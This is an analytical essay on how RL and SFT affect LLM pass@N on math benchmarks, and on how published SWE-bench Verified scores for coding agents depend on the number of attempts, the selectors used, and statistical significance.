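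Lower randomness explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, its pass@N improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

### Ruling out lucky guesses

At large N, a model can score well by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked one at random would be right once in 1,000 tries on average, and its pass@1,024 would be 64%. A base model with more varied answers would gain more from this than an RL model that keeps giving the same answers.

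Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model and the RL model each had 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its problems, and the RL model for 23.

On AIME, they removed 12 problems that a model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. Among the hardest of the remaining 18, they found sound reasoning for five of six problems that the base model solved and four of six that the RL model solved, after setting aside a seventh base-model problem as ambiguous. Guessing doesn't seem to favour the base model here, but the check covers very few problems.

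A stricter metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. Yang cites Wen and colleagues, who propose the metric and argue that RL does improve reasoning. Using it could move a crossover if many of the starting model's rare successes were lucky, but the hand checks give little reason to expect that. The metric matters less for code, because a program is unlikely to pass a full test suite by luck.

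### What distillation added

Yue and colleagues' clearest result about SFT comes from comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models trained from it, one with RL and the other, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with SFT on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The SFT model's pass@N was well above the base model's at every N, while the RL model's was not. Deng and colleagues found much the same on their 60 AIME problems.

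The SFT model's advantage here comes from its teacher as much as from SFT. DeepSeek-R1 learned much of its reasoning through RL, so the SFT model copied abilities that RL had strengthened in a larger model. The result is good evidence that SFT can raise the whole curve for a developer who has a stronger teacher, but a developer without one can't get the same gain by choosing SFT.

### Lost variety or lost ability?

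A lower pass@256 after RL may hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that ordinary RL spends most of its updates on problems where pass@256 has no room to rise. (This is a different Chen from the one who introduced HumanEval.)

The argument starts from the usual eight attempts per problem during training. If one of the eight is correct, the natural estimate of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1/8. Pass@256 is then 1 − (7/8)^256, which is effectively 1. Further updates on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but they still make the model's answers less varied, and they can hurt its performance on other problems because all problems share the same network.

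The estimate of 1/8 is too high for the hardest problems. A model will occasionally solve a problem with p = 0.001 within eight attempts, but its pass@256 on that problem is only 23%. Most problems solved within eight attempts are far easier than that, so the main point still holds.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on MATH. The share of training problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%, so it trained increasingly on problems it could already solve. Between epochs 5 and 20, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

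Some problems that the base model had failed on all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the trained model stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. So RL can make new problems solvable even when the total number solved falls. The total still matters most to someone who will run the model 256 times per task.

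Another objection is that Yue's RL models hadn't trained long enough. Yang cites the developers of ProRL-1.5B, who argue that prolonged RL across varied domains expands the set of problems a model can solve. ProRL's starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 by SFT. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) has results for the two on graph-colouring puzzles:

| Puzzle set | Starting model, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Attempts the starting model needs to match one by ProRL |
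|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14% | 100% | 33 to 64 |
| Hard | 12% | 96% | 513 to 1,024 |
| 15-vertex graphs | 10% | 100% | 257 to 512 |

On another set, with 20-vertex graphs, ProRL solved 88% of puzzles with one attempt, while the starting model solved none with one or two attempts. The starting model eventually catches up on the three sets in the table, so a plot that ends at N = 1,024 would show no lasting advantage for RL. But a user who can't run hundreds of attempts would get much better results from ProRL. The results for competition mathematics, below, are much less favourable to ProRL.

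### Adding a few worked solutions to RL

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report the largest gains at N = 256. They aimed to fix a known weakness of GRPO, which learns nothing from a problem when every attempt in the group fails.

Their method repeats a three-stage cycle three times:

1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes.
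2. A stronger model writes solutions to 20 problems, ten that are hard but solvable and ten just out of reach, and the model trains on these with SFT.
3. The model trains with GRPO on problems of a suitable difficulty.

They ran this on five starting models, one of them a base model and at least three already fine-tuned. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, it raised pass@256 by 9.8 points from the starting models, whereas plain RL lowered it by 0.5. Across all five models, the number of problems unsolved after 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350. The curriculum models solved 226 of the original 538 but, by subtraction, failed 38 problems that their starting models had solved, so some of the loss remained.

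This is evidence for combining SFT with RL, since each cycle contains an SFT step. Cai and colleagues compared the curriculum model only with the starting model and with plain RL, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the 20 solutions from the effect of choosing better RL problems. The averages also give each 30-problem AIME set as much weight as MATH-500, which has 500 problems, and one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points of its set's score.

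Another reason for caution is that DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 with one attempt in these tests. That is implausibly low for a model that learned by SFT from a strong reasoning model. A short token limit that cut off its long answers would explain the score, and some of the gains might then come from learning to finish within the limit.

### Testing a whole curve at once

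All of these arguments assume the crossings in the plots are real. Yang re-examined the crossings in September 2026 and found that many could be noise.

The usual plot has a separate error bar at each N. A 95% error bar misses the true value 5% of the time at that N, so a reader who scans 128 values for any place where RL falls behind has many chances to find one by accident. The points also come from the same attempts. If the RL model's score is too low by chance at N = 100, it will be too low at N = 101 as well, so a long run of negative values may reflect a single chance result. Showing a crossover also requires showing that RL is ahead at some small N and behind at a larger one.

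Yang's test uses the same problems for both models. For each problem i, it takes the estimated pass@N of the RL model minus that of the starting model, $d_i(N)$. The average over all m problems is $\hat D(N)$, with standard error $\hat\sigma(N)$. The band around the curve is

$$\hat D(N) \pm c\,\hat\sigma(N)$$

where c is large enough for the band to contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. To find c, the procedure gives each problem a random multiplier $g_i$ from a standard normal distribution and computes

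$$\max_N \left|\frac{1}{m\,\hat\sigma(N)}\sum_{i=1}^m g_i\left[d_i(N)-\hat D(N)\right]\right|$$

It repeats this 4,000 times, and c is the 95th percentile of the results. Each problem keeps the same multiplier at every N, which preserves the correlation between neighbouring points. The data support a crossover only if the whole band is above zero at some N and below zero at a larger one.

In one of the comparisons up to N = 128, c was 2.55. This is between the 1.96 used for separate error bars, which is too lenient, and the value of about 3.5 required if the 128 values are treated as unrelated tests, which is too strict. In a simulation of one model pair, the stricter correction detected a real loss 11% of the time, compared with 22% for the shared multipliers.

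Yang applied the test to nine public RL models at token limits of roughly 3,000 to 16,000, with 1,000 problems and at least 128 attempts at each. Here p is the probability of seeing a loss as strong as the observed one if RL were never behind:

| RL model | Starting model | First N at which it trails | p | Crossover supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo 7B | Base | 25 | 0.017 | Narrowly |
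| SimpleRL-Zoo 14B | Base | 34 | 0.15 | No |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 32B | Base | 34 | 0.050 | No |
| SimpleRL-Zoo Llama 8B | Base | 74 | 0.41 | No |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Fine-tuned | 27 | 0.029 | No |
| ProRL-1.5B | Fine-tuned | 56 | 0.20 | No |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 1.5B | Base | Never | >0.99 | No |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Base | Never | >0.99 | No |
| LUFFY-1.5B | Base | Never | >0.99 | No |

Yue and colleagues had used the first four models. The curves visibly cross for all four, but only the 7B model's band ever falls below zero, starting at N = 114 and by less than a tenth of a point. Even that result is not significant after correcting for testing four models, which requires the smallest p to be below 0.0125.

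Failing to detect a crossover doesn't show that there is none. In Yang's simulations, the ProRL comparison had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss as large as its apparent one. The re-test also used different problems from those in the most striking of Yue's plots. Yang didn't test the nine-point gap on Minerva, which is more than three times the largest loss in the table's comparisons.

### How a token limit changes the verdict

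An evaluator has to stop a model that keeps writing, and usually counts an unfinished answer as wrong. If one model writes longer answers, a tight limit penalises it more. Yang ran DeepScaleR-1.5B and its starting model on the same 1,000 problems at three limits:

| Token limit | Unfinished, starting model | Unfinished, DeepScaleR | DeepScaleR's lead at N = 1 | First N at which it trails | Verdict |
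|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | Never | No crossing |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | 27 | Visible but unsupported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | 15 | Supported |

Every row used the same models and problems, but the middle row used 256 attempts per problem and the others used 64. A reader would conclude that RL never falls behind after seeing only the first row, but would conclude the opposite after seeing only the last.

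This matters for SFT because DeepScaleR and ProRL both started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, an SFT model that imitates long reasoning. More than half of DeepScaleR's lead over that model at a limit of 8,000 tokens disappeared at 32,000. For a user who must stop at 8,000 tokens, the RL model is better by 19 points, but that lead reflects brevity as well as problem-solving.

The token limit can also hurt the RL model. On two sets of short Python problems, DeepScaleR and ProRL beat their starting model with one attempt and an 8,000-token limit. With a 2,000-token limit, they left 61% to 82% of answers unfinished, compared with 50% for the starting model, and both scored below it at every N up to 64.

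A higher token limit doesn't always help. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the base model for two of the models in the nine-model table, failed to finish 78% of its answers with a limit of 8,000 tokens and 77% with a limit of 32,000. The RL-trained models' large lead over it comes partly from having learned to end their answers.

### Four fine-tuned models at 32,000 tokens

For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any that appeared in DeepScaleR's training set, and gave every model 128 attempts at each with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. All four RL models in this test started from SFT models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, so the comparison is between SFT and SFT followed by RL:

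| RL model | pass@1, SFT model | pass@1, after RL | Gap at N = 128 | N at which RL first falls behind (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60% | 68% | −2.0 points | 11 to 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60% | 72% | −2.1 points | 12 to 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 74% | 80% | +0.8 points | No supported loss |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74% | 78% | −0.1 points | No supported loss |

The test supports a crossover for both 1.5B models but for neither 7B model. Size alone is unlikely to explain this, because three larger SimpleRL-Zoo models visibly crossed in the earlier test, though weakly. The 7B pairs also differ from the 1.5B pairs in their training recipes, and either 7B pair might still cross beyond 128 attempts.

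The 1.5B SFT model still left 7.8% of its answers unfinished. If some of those would have been correct with a longer limit, RL's loss at large N would be bigger and its lead at small N smaller. Yang calculated that DeepScaleR's crossover holds unless more than 83% of the failed unfinished answers would have been correct, in which case its lead at small N is no longer certain.

With a single attempt, RL improved all four SFT models by about four to eleven points. With 128 attempts and a perfect judge, the RL models scored between 2.1 points lower and 0.8 points higher than the SFT models. A user with an imperfect selector would rarely notice a two-point loss that appears only with a perfect judge.

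### Problems that lock onto one wrong answer

RL's effects varied widely between problems, which the average doesn't show. ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. The results were similar in both halves of the 128 attempts (53 and 52 successes for one problem, none for the other), so this wasn't luck.

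A simple formula shows how this can happen. Suppose RL raises every answer's probability π(y) to a power s above 1, which favours the common answers, and also multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a factor w. The new success rate q satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = w\,\frac{\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi(y)^{s}}{\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}\pi(y)^{s}}$$

With s = 1, this is the ideal RL solution, which raises every success rate between 0 and 1. Now take s = 2, w = 5 and two problems that each have a single correct answer with probability p = 0.1. On the first, the other 0.9 is spread evenly over 90 wrong answers, and q rises to 85%. On the second, one wrong answer has the entire 0.9, and q falls to 6% because sharpening amplifies that answer.

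Yang found that the RL-trained models' losses at large N come from a small group of problems that the SFT model solved at least once and the RL-trained model never solved. DeepScaleR and ProRL each had 33 such problems out of 1,060 (3.1%), failing all 128 attempts at each one. DeepScaleR also solved 12 problems that the SFT model never solved, and ProRL solved 11. Across the model pairs whose curves crossed, this group made up about 2% to 3% of all problems. Success rates on other hard problems mostly improved.

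Removing the locked problems makes every crossover disappear, largely because of how the gap is calculated. The gap at N = 128 depends only on the problems gained and lost, so removing all the lost ones must leave a gap of zero or more. Some problems are also locked only by chance. If p is 1/128 both before and after RL, the RL-trained model has a 37% chance of failing all 128 attempts, even if the starting model succeeded once.

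In the test with a limit of 16,000 tokens, ProRL had 22 locked problems, each of which the starting model had solved between 1 and 18 times in 256 attempts. Yang got better evidence by drawing 4,096 more ProRL attempts at each problem. ProRL still had not solved 13 of them after 4,352 attempts at each.

Running out of tokens didn't cause the failures, since more than 99% of attempts ended normally with a final answer. A recheck found no correct answers that the grader had missed. On the locked problems, a single wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of attempts at 32,000 tokens, compared with 32% on equally hard problems that hadn't locked. In about half the cases, that answer was also the starting model's most common wrong answer.

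One locked problem asks for the volume left in a unit cube after removing every point whose taxicab distance to a corner is less than 3/5. The piece removed at each corner has volume 9/250, and subtracting eight of them leaves 89/125. But neighbouring pieces overlap along the 12 edges, by 1/3000 each, so the right answer is 179/250. The SFT model found it once in 128 attempts. DeepScaleR answered 89/125 in 125 of 128. In some of those attempts it identified the overlap, then dismissed it and returned to the simpler calculation.

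Yang had ProRL continue from the opening of one of the starting model's correct solutions on each of nine locked problems, but this seldom helped. ProRL never reached the right answer when given the first 128 tokens. When given 4,096 tokens, it succeeded 17% of the time, and 32 of those 44 successes came from one problem.

Both sides of the dispute over lost variety are partly right. RL taught these models to solve some new problems and made many hard ones much easier. On a small minority of problems, it replaced a rare correct answer with a confident wrong one, and more sampling doesn't recover the correct answer.

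### How many problems a fair test needs

Suppose the RL model loses a share a of a benchmark's m problems and gains a share b. With N equal to the number of attempts collected, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{m}}$$

For DeepScaleR at 32,000 tokens, a is 3.1%, b is 1.1% and m is 1,060, which gives 0.63 points. Multiplying by c = 2.55 gives a band of ±1.6 points, just narrow enough to confirm a two-point loss. On a 500-task benchmark with the same shares, the band would be about ±2.3 points, too wide to confirm the same loss. Models that disagree on more tasks would need a larger benchmark.

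Extra attempts can't substitute for extra problems. The variance of the gap comes partly from differences between problems and partly from chance within each problem. More attempts per problem shrink only the second part, while more problems shrink both. Yang compared two ways of dividing about a million attempts on the DeepScaleR comparison at 16,000 tokens, using a strict threshold of p < 0.01. The test would detect the loss 88% of the time with 4,000 problems and 128 attempts per problem by each model, but 49% of the time with 1,000 problems and 512 attempts.

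The number of attempts per problem still has to reach the largest N in the claim, because a curve extrapolated past the sampled attempts can get the direction of the difference wrong. Any further attempts should go to new problems. For ProRL at 16,000 tokens, an 80% chance of detecting the loss would take about 8,000 problems with 256 attempts per problem from each model, or roughly four million attempts in total.

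Yang also recommends publishing the token limit and the share of unfinished answers for both models, then raising the limit to see whether the ranking changes. This check matters most when the SFT model writes long solutions and the RL model trained from it writes short ones.

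## Coding-agent scores published with different numbers of attempts

Developers mostly compare coding agents on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, and they choose how many attempts to report. Two 32-billion-parameter agents from 2025 show how much that choice can matter.

R2E-Gym-32B is an SFT agent from Jain, Singh and colleagues' *R2E-Gym* (2025). They built practice tasks from the commit history of open-source Python projects, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt 4,578 of them, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 3,321 successful attempts.

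DeepSWE-Preview is an RL agent from Together AI and the Agentica project. (A later benchmark is also called DeepSWE.) According to Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), training started from Qwen3-32B and used no example solutions. It used about 4,500 of the R2E-Gym tasks, with a reward of 1 for a patch that passed the tests and 0 for anything else. The run had 200 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 102,000 in total.

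The two agents are easier to compare than most pairs because they share a pool of training tasks and run in the same project's software.

### One attempt, best of 16 and best of 26

| SWE-bench Verified | R2E-Gym-32B (SFT) | DeepSWE-Preview (RL) |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 34.4% | 42.2% |
| best@8 | – | 57.9% |
| best@16 | 49.4% | 59.0% |
| best@26 | 51.0% | – |
| pass@16 | – | 71.0% |
| pass@26 | 64.4% | – |

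DeepSWE-Preview, the RL agent, leads R2E-Gym-32B by 7.8 points with one attempt per issue and by 9.6 points with best-of-16 selection for both. Its pass@16 is also higher. Pass@N can't fall as N grows, so R2E-Gym-32B's pass@16 is at most the 64.4% it reaches at a larger N, which is 6.6 points below DeepSWE-Preview's pass@16. The scores show no sign that R2E-Gym-32B overtakes DeepSWE-Preview at any N up to 16.

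The best published score for R2E-Gym-32B, which was trained with SFT, uses multiple attempts and is 8.8 points higher than the single-attempt score for DeepSWE-Preview, which was trained with RL (51.0% to 42.2%). If DeepSWE-Preview gets the extra attempts instead, it leads by 24.6 points (59.0% to 34.4%). All four scores are correct and come from the developers' own reports.

Both projects used what Jain and colleagues call a hybrid selector. A verifier model reads each trajectory and estimates the chance that it succeeded. The selector keeps only the top-rated attempts and ranks them using tests written by another model, with the verifier's estimate breaking ties. Together AI trained its own verifier, but the two selectors worked about equally well. R2E-Gym-32B's best@26 closes 55% of the gap between its pass@1 and pass@26, and DeepSWE-Preview's best@16 closes 58% of the gap between its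 pass@1 and pass@16.

With the hybrid selector, R2E-Gym-32B needs fewer than 16 attempts to match the 42.2% that DeepSWE-Preview scores in one attempt. Its score levelled off only slightly above that, at 43.7% with generated tests alone and 42.8% with the trajectory-reading verifier alone. When Jain and colleagues showed the verifier only the final patches, 26 attempts gave 37.6%, still below DeepSWE-Preview's single-attempt score.

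The number of generated tests also affects the score. Increasing the attempts from 16 to 21 raised the hybrid score from 47.6% to 48.4%, while keeping 16 attempts and running the test-writing agent five more times raised it to 49.3%. So "best of 16" doesn't fully describe a system unless its developers also say how many sets of tests it used.

These results compare the two agents fairly but are a poor comparison of SFT and RL, because the starting models differ. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 7.0% of issues before training and Qwen3-32B about 23%, so SFT added roughly 27 points and RL roughly 19. I wouldn't read much into SFT's larger gain either, since the first points are probably easier to gain and the 7.0% seems to come from a test in different software. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same 7.0% for that model in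 OpenHands, a general-purpose agent program.

Together AI's short passage on failed experiments describes a more closely matched comparison. The company trained four SFT models from Qwen3-32B on trajectories by Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and found them slightly weaker than SWE-agent-LM-32B, an SFT agent that scores 40.2%. If "slightly" means a point or two, RL's lead over SFT from the same starting model was about three or four points, roughly half the 7.8 points in the table. Running RL on those four models brought no improvement after 100 steps.

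### How a lead of 12 points breaks down

Together AI compared DeepSWE-Preview's 59% with the 47% of Skywork-SWE-32B, which it treated as the best open-weight agent until then, and reported a lead of 12 points. Both are selected scores, so the comparison looks matched. But Skywork-SWE's score is the best of 8 attempts, chosen by a verifier that runs no tests, while DeepSWE-Preview's is the best of 16, chosen by the hybrid selector. The other published scores make it possible to split the lead:

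- 4.2 points were already there with one attempt each (42.2% against 38.0%).
- 6.7 points arose because choosing among eight attempts added 15.7 points for DeepSWE-Preview and only 9.0 for Skywork-SWE.
- 1.1 points came from going from 8 attempts to 16.

The middle part, 6.7 points, could come from the agent, if DeepSWE-Preview's attempts are more varied, or from the selector. Together AI reports that either half of its hybrid selector adds a little over 10 points when used alone. That is close to Skywork-SWE's gain of 9.0, so most of the 6.7 points probably came from the selector.

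Jain and colleagues had already published a score of 51.0% for R2E-Gym-32B, which is higher than 47% and would reduce the lead to eight points. Together AI's table lists only that agent's one-attempt score of 34.4%.

Agentica's *DeepSWE-Preview* model card, the page where people download the weights, opens with the claim that the model achieves 59.0%. Its results table does give N for every score that used best-of-N selection. Anyone who runs the agent once per issue should expect about 42%.

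### 500 patches in a pass@1 column

Wei and colleagues' table of pass@1 scores mixes three values of N. Llama3-SWE-RL-70B's score is the best of 500 patches, SWE-Fixer-72B's 30.2% comes from a single attempt, and SWE-Gym-32B's 32.0% is the best of 16 trajectories. Pan and colleagues, who trained SWE-Gym-32B with SFT on only 491 trajectories, measured 20.6% for one attempt. SWE-Gym-32B is therefore 1.8 points above SWE-Fixer-72B in the table, but 9.6 points below it when both models get one attempt.

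Wei and colleagues did publish how their own score depends on the number of patches, with 30 generated tests per issue throughout:

| Patches per issue | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues solved | 33.6% | 35.6% | 37.0% | 40.0% | 40.6% | 41.0% |

(Their text puts the 33.6% at 20 patches, while the labels on their chart's axis begin at 40. The chart has six scores and only five labels, so 20 is probably right.)

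The RL model's nine-point lead shrinks to 1.6 points when it samples 20 patches, close to the 16 trajectories behind SWE-Gym-32B's score. Most of the benefit of extra patches came within the first 160, and going from 160 to 500 added one point. The number of tests mattered less, since 500 patches with a single test per issue gave 38.8%.

The paper's fair comparison is its one-edit test, in which the RL model scored about five points higher than an SFT model trained from the same starting model. Each model got the correct files and made a single edit, so the test doesn't show how much of that lead would remain in the full pipeline with 500 patches.

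The one-edit test also compared models with different numbers of samples, but the comparison still holds because the models with fewer samples won. The starting model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, solved 5.4% with one greedy edit, largely because only 12.2% of its edits had the right format. Wei and colleagues then gave it 20 samples and a majority vote, which raised its score to 16.6%, still far below what either trained model scored with one edit. Both trained models got the format right about 96% of the time, so formatting doesn't explain RL's five-point lead over SFT.

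### Published scores with their N

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one model under two set-ups, showing how much a score depends on the software around the weights. (This Yang is not the one who re-tested public RL models.) Moonshot AI trained the model by continuing to pre-train Qwen2.5-72B-Base on GitHub data, then applying SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, then RL. The model runs in a fixed pipeline and writes both the patches and the tests used to choose among them. It solves 48.0% of issues with one patch and one test per issue, and 60.4% with 40 of each. Using three patches and three tests solves more issues than taking a majority vote among 40 patches.

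They then fine-tuned the same model on 5,016 trajectories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which turned it into a free-running agent that solves 48.6% in one attempt, practically the same as the pipeline. The agent's pass@10 is 74.0%, and the pipeline needs 30 attempts to reach 73.8%. But an agent's attempt can run to 100 turns, so 10 of them may not take less compute than 30 pipeline attempts.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Swiss*, unusually report the gain from RL separately from the gain from selection. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 10,254 examples from DeepSeek-R1-0528 of finding the right files, writing patches and writing tests, then ran 290 steps of RL on patch-writing alone. With one patch per issue, the model solved 36.0% of issues after SFT and 45.0% after RL. Selecting among several patches raised the RL model's score to 58.0%, and a heavier selection set-up raised it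 to 60.2%, the score in the paper's abstract. RL accounts for 9 of the 24.2 points between 36.0% and 60.2%, and selection accounts for the rest.

The table collects these agents in order of pass@1, with the N behind each other score in brackets.

| Agent | Training | pass@1 | Selected score | Ceiling (pass@N) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym-32B | SFT | 20.6% | 32.0% (16) | 42.8% (16) | Pan and colleagues |
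| R2E-Gym-32B | SFT | 34.4% | 51.0% (26) | 64.4% (26) | Jain and colleagues |
| SWE-Swiss-32B, before RL | SFT | 36.0% | – | – | He and colleagues |
| Skywork-SWE-32B | SFT | 38.0% | 47.0% (8) | – | Agentica |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | SFT | 40.2% | – | – | Agentica |
| DeepSWE-Preview (32B) | RL | 42.2% | 59.0% (16) | 71.0% (16) | Together AI |
| SWE-Swiss-32B | SFT, then RL | 45.0% | 58.0% (40) | – | He and colleagues |
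| Kimi-Dev-72B, pipeline | SFT, then RL | 48.0% | 60.4% (40) | 73.8% (30) | Yang and colleagues |
| Kimi-Dev-72B, agent | SFT, RL, then SFT | 48.6% | – | 74.0% (10) | Yang and colleagues |
| Llama3-SWE-RL-70B | RL | – | 41.0% (500) | – | Wei and colleagues |

The N of 40 for SWE-Swiss-32B comes from Yang and colleagues, who list its score as 58.2% rather than 58.0%. They say that every system in their pipeline table except Llama3-SWE-RL-70B used 40 patches and 40 tests. Llama3-SWE-RL-70B would have scored 35.6% with 40 patches, so its extra patches raised its score by about five points and the comparison understates Kimi-Dev's lead.

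Six of the agents have both a one-attempt score and a score after selection from several attempts, and the two scores rank them differently. Skywork-SWE-32B scores 3.6 points higher than R2E-Gym-32B with one attempt, but 4.0 points lower when its answer is selected from 8 attempts and R2E-Gym-32B's from 26. SWE-Swiss-32B scores 2.8 points higher than DeepSWE-Preview with one attempt but 1.0 point lower after selection, although it had more than twice as many attempts.

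The selected scores of Kimi-Dev and SWE-Swiss also depend on how well the trained model writes tests, because both systems use its tests to select a patch. RL taught Kimi-Dev to write both patches and tests, so some of its selected score may come from better selection. That is a legitimate gain for someone who deploys the whole system, but it makes the selected score a poor measure of how well the model fixes bugs.

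The Kimi-Dev agent was trained with RL and then, in the last stage, with SFT on another model's trajectories. It could be called either an SFT agent or an RL agent, so I'd be suspicious of any comparison of the two groups' average scores that had to assign it to one of them.

None of these agents is near the state of the art in late 2026, and larger models had already passed them in 2025. Yang and colleagues list one-attempt scores of 69.6% for Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters, and 74.9% for GPT-5. Qwen3-Coder's score is close to the highest that DeepSWE-Preview could reach with 16 attempts and a perfect judge. Higher one-attempt scores also leave less room for selection to help. Shum and colleagues found that choosing from 32 attempts added 10.4 points for Qwen3-Coder-Flash but 7.6 for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

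### Fine-tuning on successes against choosing from eight

Pan and colleagues ran a small experiment comparing selection among several attempts with a basic form of RL on the same models. They used MoatlessTools, an issue-fixing pipeline, and tested on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. In each of two rounds, the model made 30 attempts at each of 230 training tasks, and they fine-tuned it on its successful attempts. They then trained a verifier to choose among eight attempts per issue.

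| Model | Before training | After two rounds | Best of 8, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7.0% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| 32B | 19.0% | 19.7% | 26.3% |

After 13,800 practice attempts, the 32B model solved two more of the 300 issues, and it solved about 20 more when the answer was chosen from eight attempts at each issue. In OpenHands, which gives the agent more freedom, adding 868 of the 32B agent's own successful attempts to the 491 teacher trajectories in its training data lowered its SWE-bench Lite score from 15.3% to 8.7%.

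This was an early, weak form of RL. The Nebius agent in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later nearly doubled its score when full RL followed this kind of fine-tuning. Still, given Pan and colleagues' results, a developer with little money for training might try a verifier first.

### Scores that lose their N when copied

Papers often omit the number of attempts when they copy a score from another paper's table. Wei and colleagues list SWE-Gym-32B's 32.0% in their pass@1 column, and He and colleagues list it in their main table without an N, next to agents that made one attempt.

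The same happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model. Jain and colleagues give it two scores, 62.3% and 70.3%, and mark the higher one as selected from an unspecified number of attempts. He and colleagues list the 70.3% without that note, in the same table as Claude 4 Sonnet's 72.7%, which Yang and colleagues identify as a one-attempt score. The newer model therefore appears to have gained 2.4 points, but the gain is 10.4 points when both models are scored on one attempt.

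In their chart of open models, He and colleagues do mark which scores involved selection. Shum and colleagues also separate single-attempt scores from selected ones in their chart, which lists Kimi-Dev at 48.0% for a single attempt and 60.4% with selection, and DeepSWE-Preview at 42.2% and 59.0%. Yang and colleagues report the two kinds of score in separate tables. Any of these conventions works, and the simplest is to print N next to the score.

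SWE-bench accepts only one patch per issue, so a developer can't submit 16 and count any success. But the rule doesn't limit how many patches the system generates and discards before choosing that one, which means leaderboard scores can still reflect different numbers of attempts.

### Which gaps are larger than chance

Many of the gaps between these agents are small enough to be luck. When two systems attempt the same 500 issues, the only issues that tell them apart are the ones that exactly one of them solves. Call the number of such issues D. If the systems were equally good, each of those issues would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the difference in issues solved would have a standard deviation of √D. For a gap to pass the usual 95% test, it has to be larger than about

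$$1.96\sqrt{D}$$

issues. If two agents disagree on 100 of the 500 issues, the gap must be at least 20 issues, or 4 points. If they disagree on 200, it must be 28 issues, or 5.6 points. Two unrelated agents that each solve 60% would disagree on 240, but real agents tend to find the same issues easy, so the true number is usually lower.

By this test, the top selected scores in the table are tied. Kimi-Dev's 60.4% is one issue ahead of SWE-Swiss-32B's 60.2%, a difference that can't be significant however closely the two systems agree on the other issues. Kimi-Dev is seven issues ahead of DeepSWE-Preview's 59.0%, but that would be significant only if the two systems disagreed on no more than about a dozen issues in total, which is very unlikely for models from different laboratories. The swap in rank between SWE-Swiss-32B and DeepSWE-Preview after selection depends on a difference of five issues.

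The main comparison is much better supported. With the best of 16 attempts each, DeepSWE-Preview solves 48 more issues than R2E-Gym-32B, a gap that passes the test however many issues only one of the two models solves. With one attempt each, the gap is 39 issues, which would pass unless there were nearly 400 such issues. DeepSWE-Preview's one-attempt score is also an average over 16 runs, so one lucky run can't explain it.

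The 5.2-point gap between SFT and RL in the matched test by Wei and colleagues is less secure than its size suggests. It amounts to 26 issues, which is statistically significant at the 5% level only if the two models' results differ on no more than about 175 issues. Two unrelated models with those scores would differ on about 219. These two share a starting model, so they probably differ on fewer, and I think the gap is more likely real than not. But it came from a single greedy edit per issue, and several runs would have settled the question with little extra compute.

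### Starting models, software and training data

These systems' scores still differ widely when N and the selector are the same. SWE-Gym-32B and R2E-Gym-32B are both SFT agents trained from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but their single-attempt scores are 13.8 points apart, nearly twice the gap between R2E-Gym-32B and DeepSWE-Preview. Two SFT projects with different data can therefore differ by more than an SFT project and an RL project do. Comparing scores at unequal N is also informative here, because R2E-Gym-32B scores higher with one attempt (34.4%) than SWE-Gym-32B does with the best of 16 (32.0%).

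The starting model matters about as much. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of their 72B model on the same 5,016 agent trajectories and ran each three times on the 500 issues. The version built on the base model succeeded in 578 of 1,500 attempts (38.5%). The version that had already been through extra pre-training, SFT and RL succeeded in 718 (47.9%). A results table would list both as agents trained with SFT on the same data.

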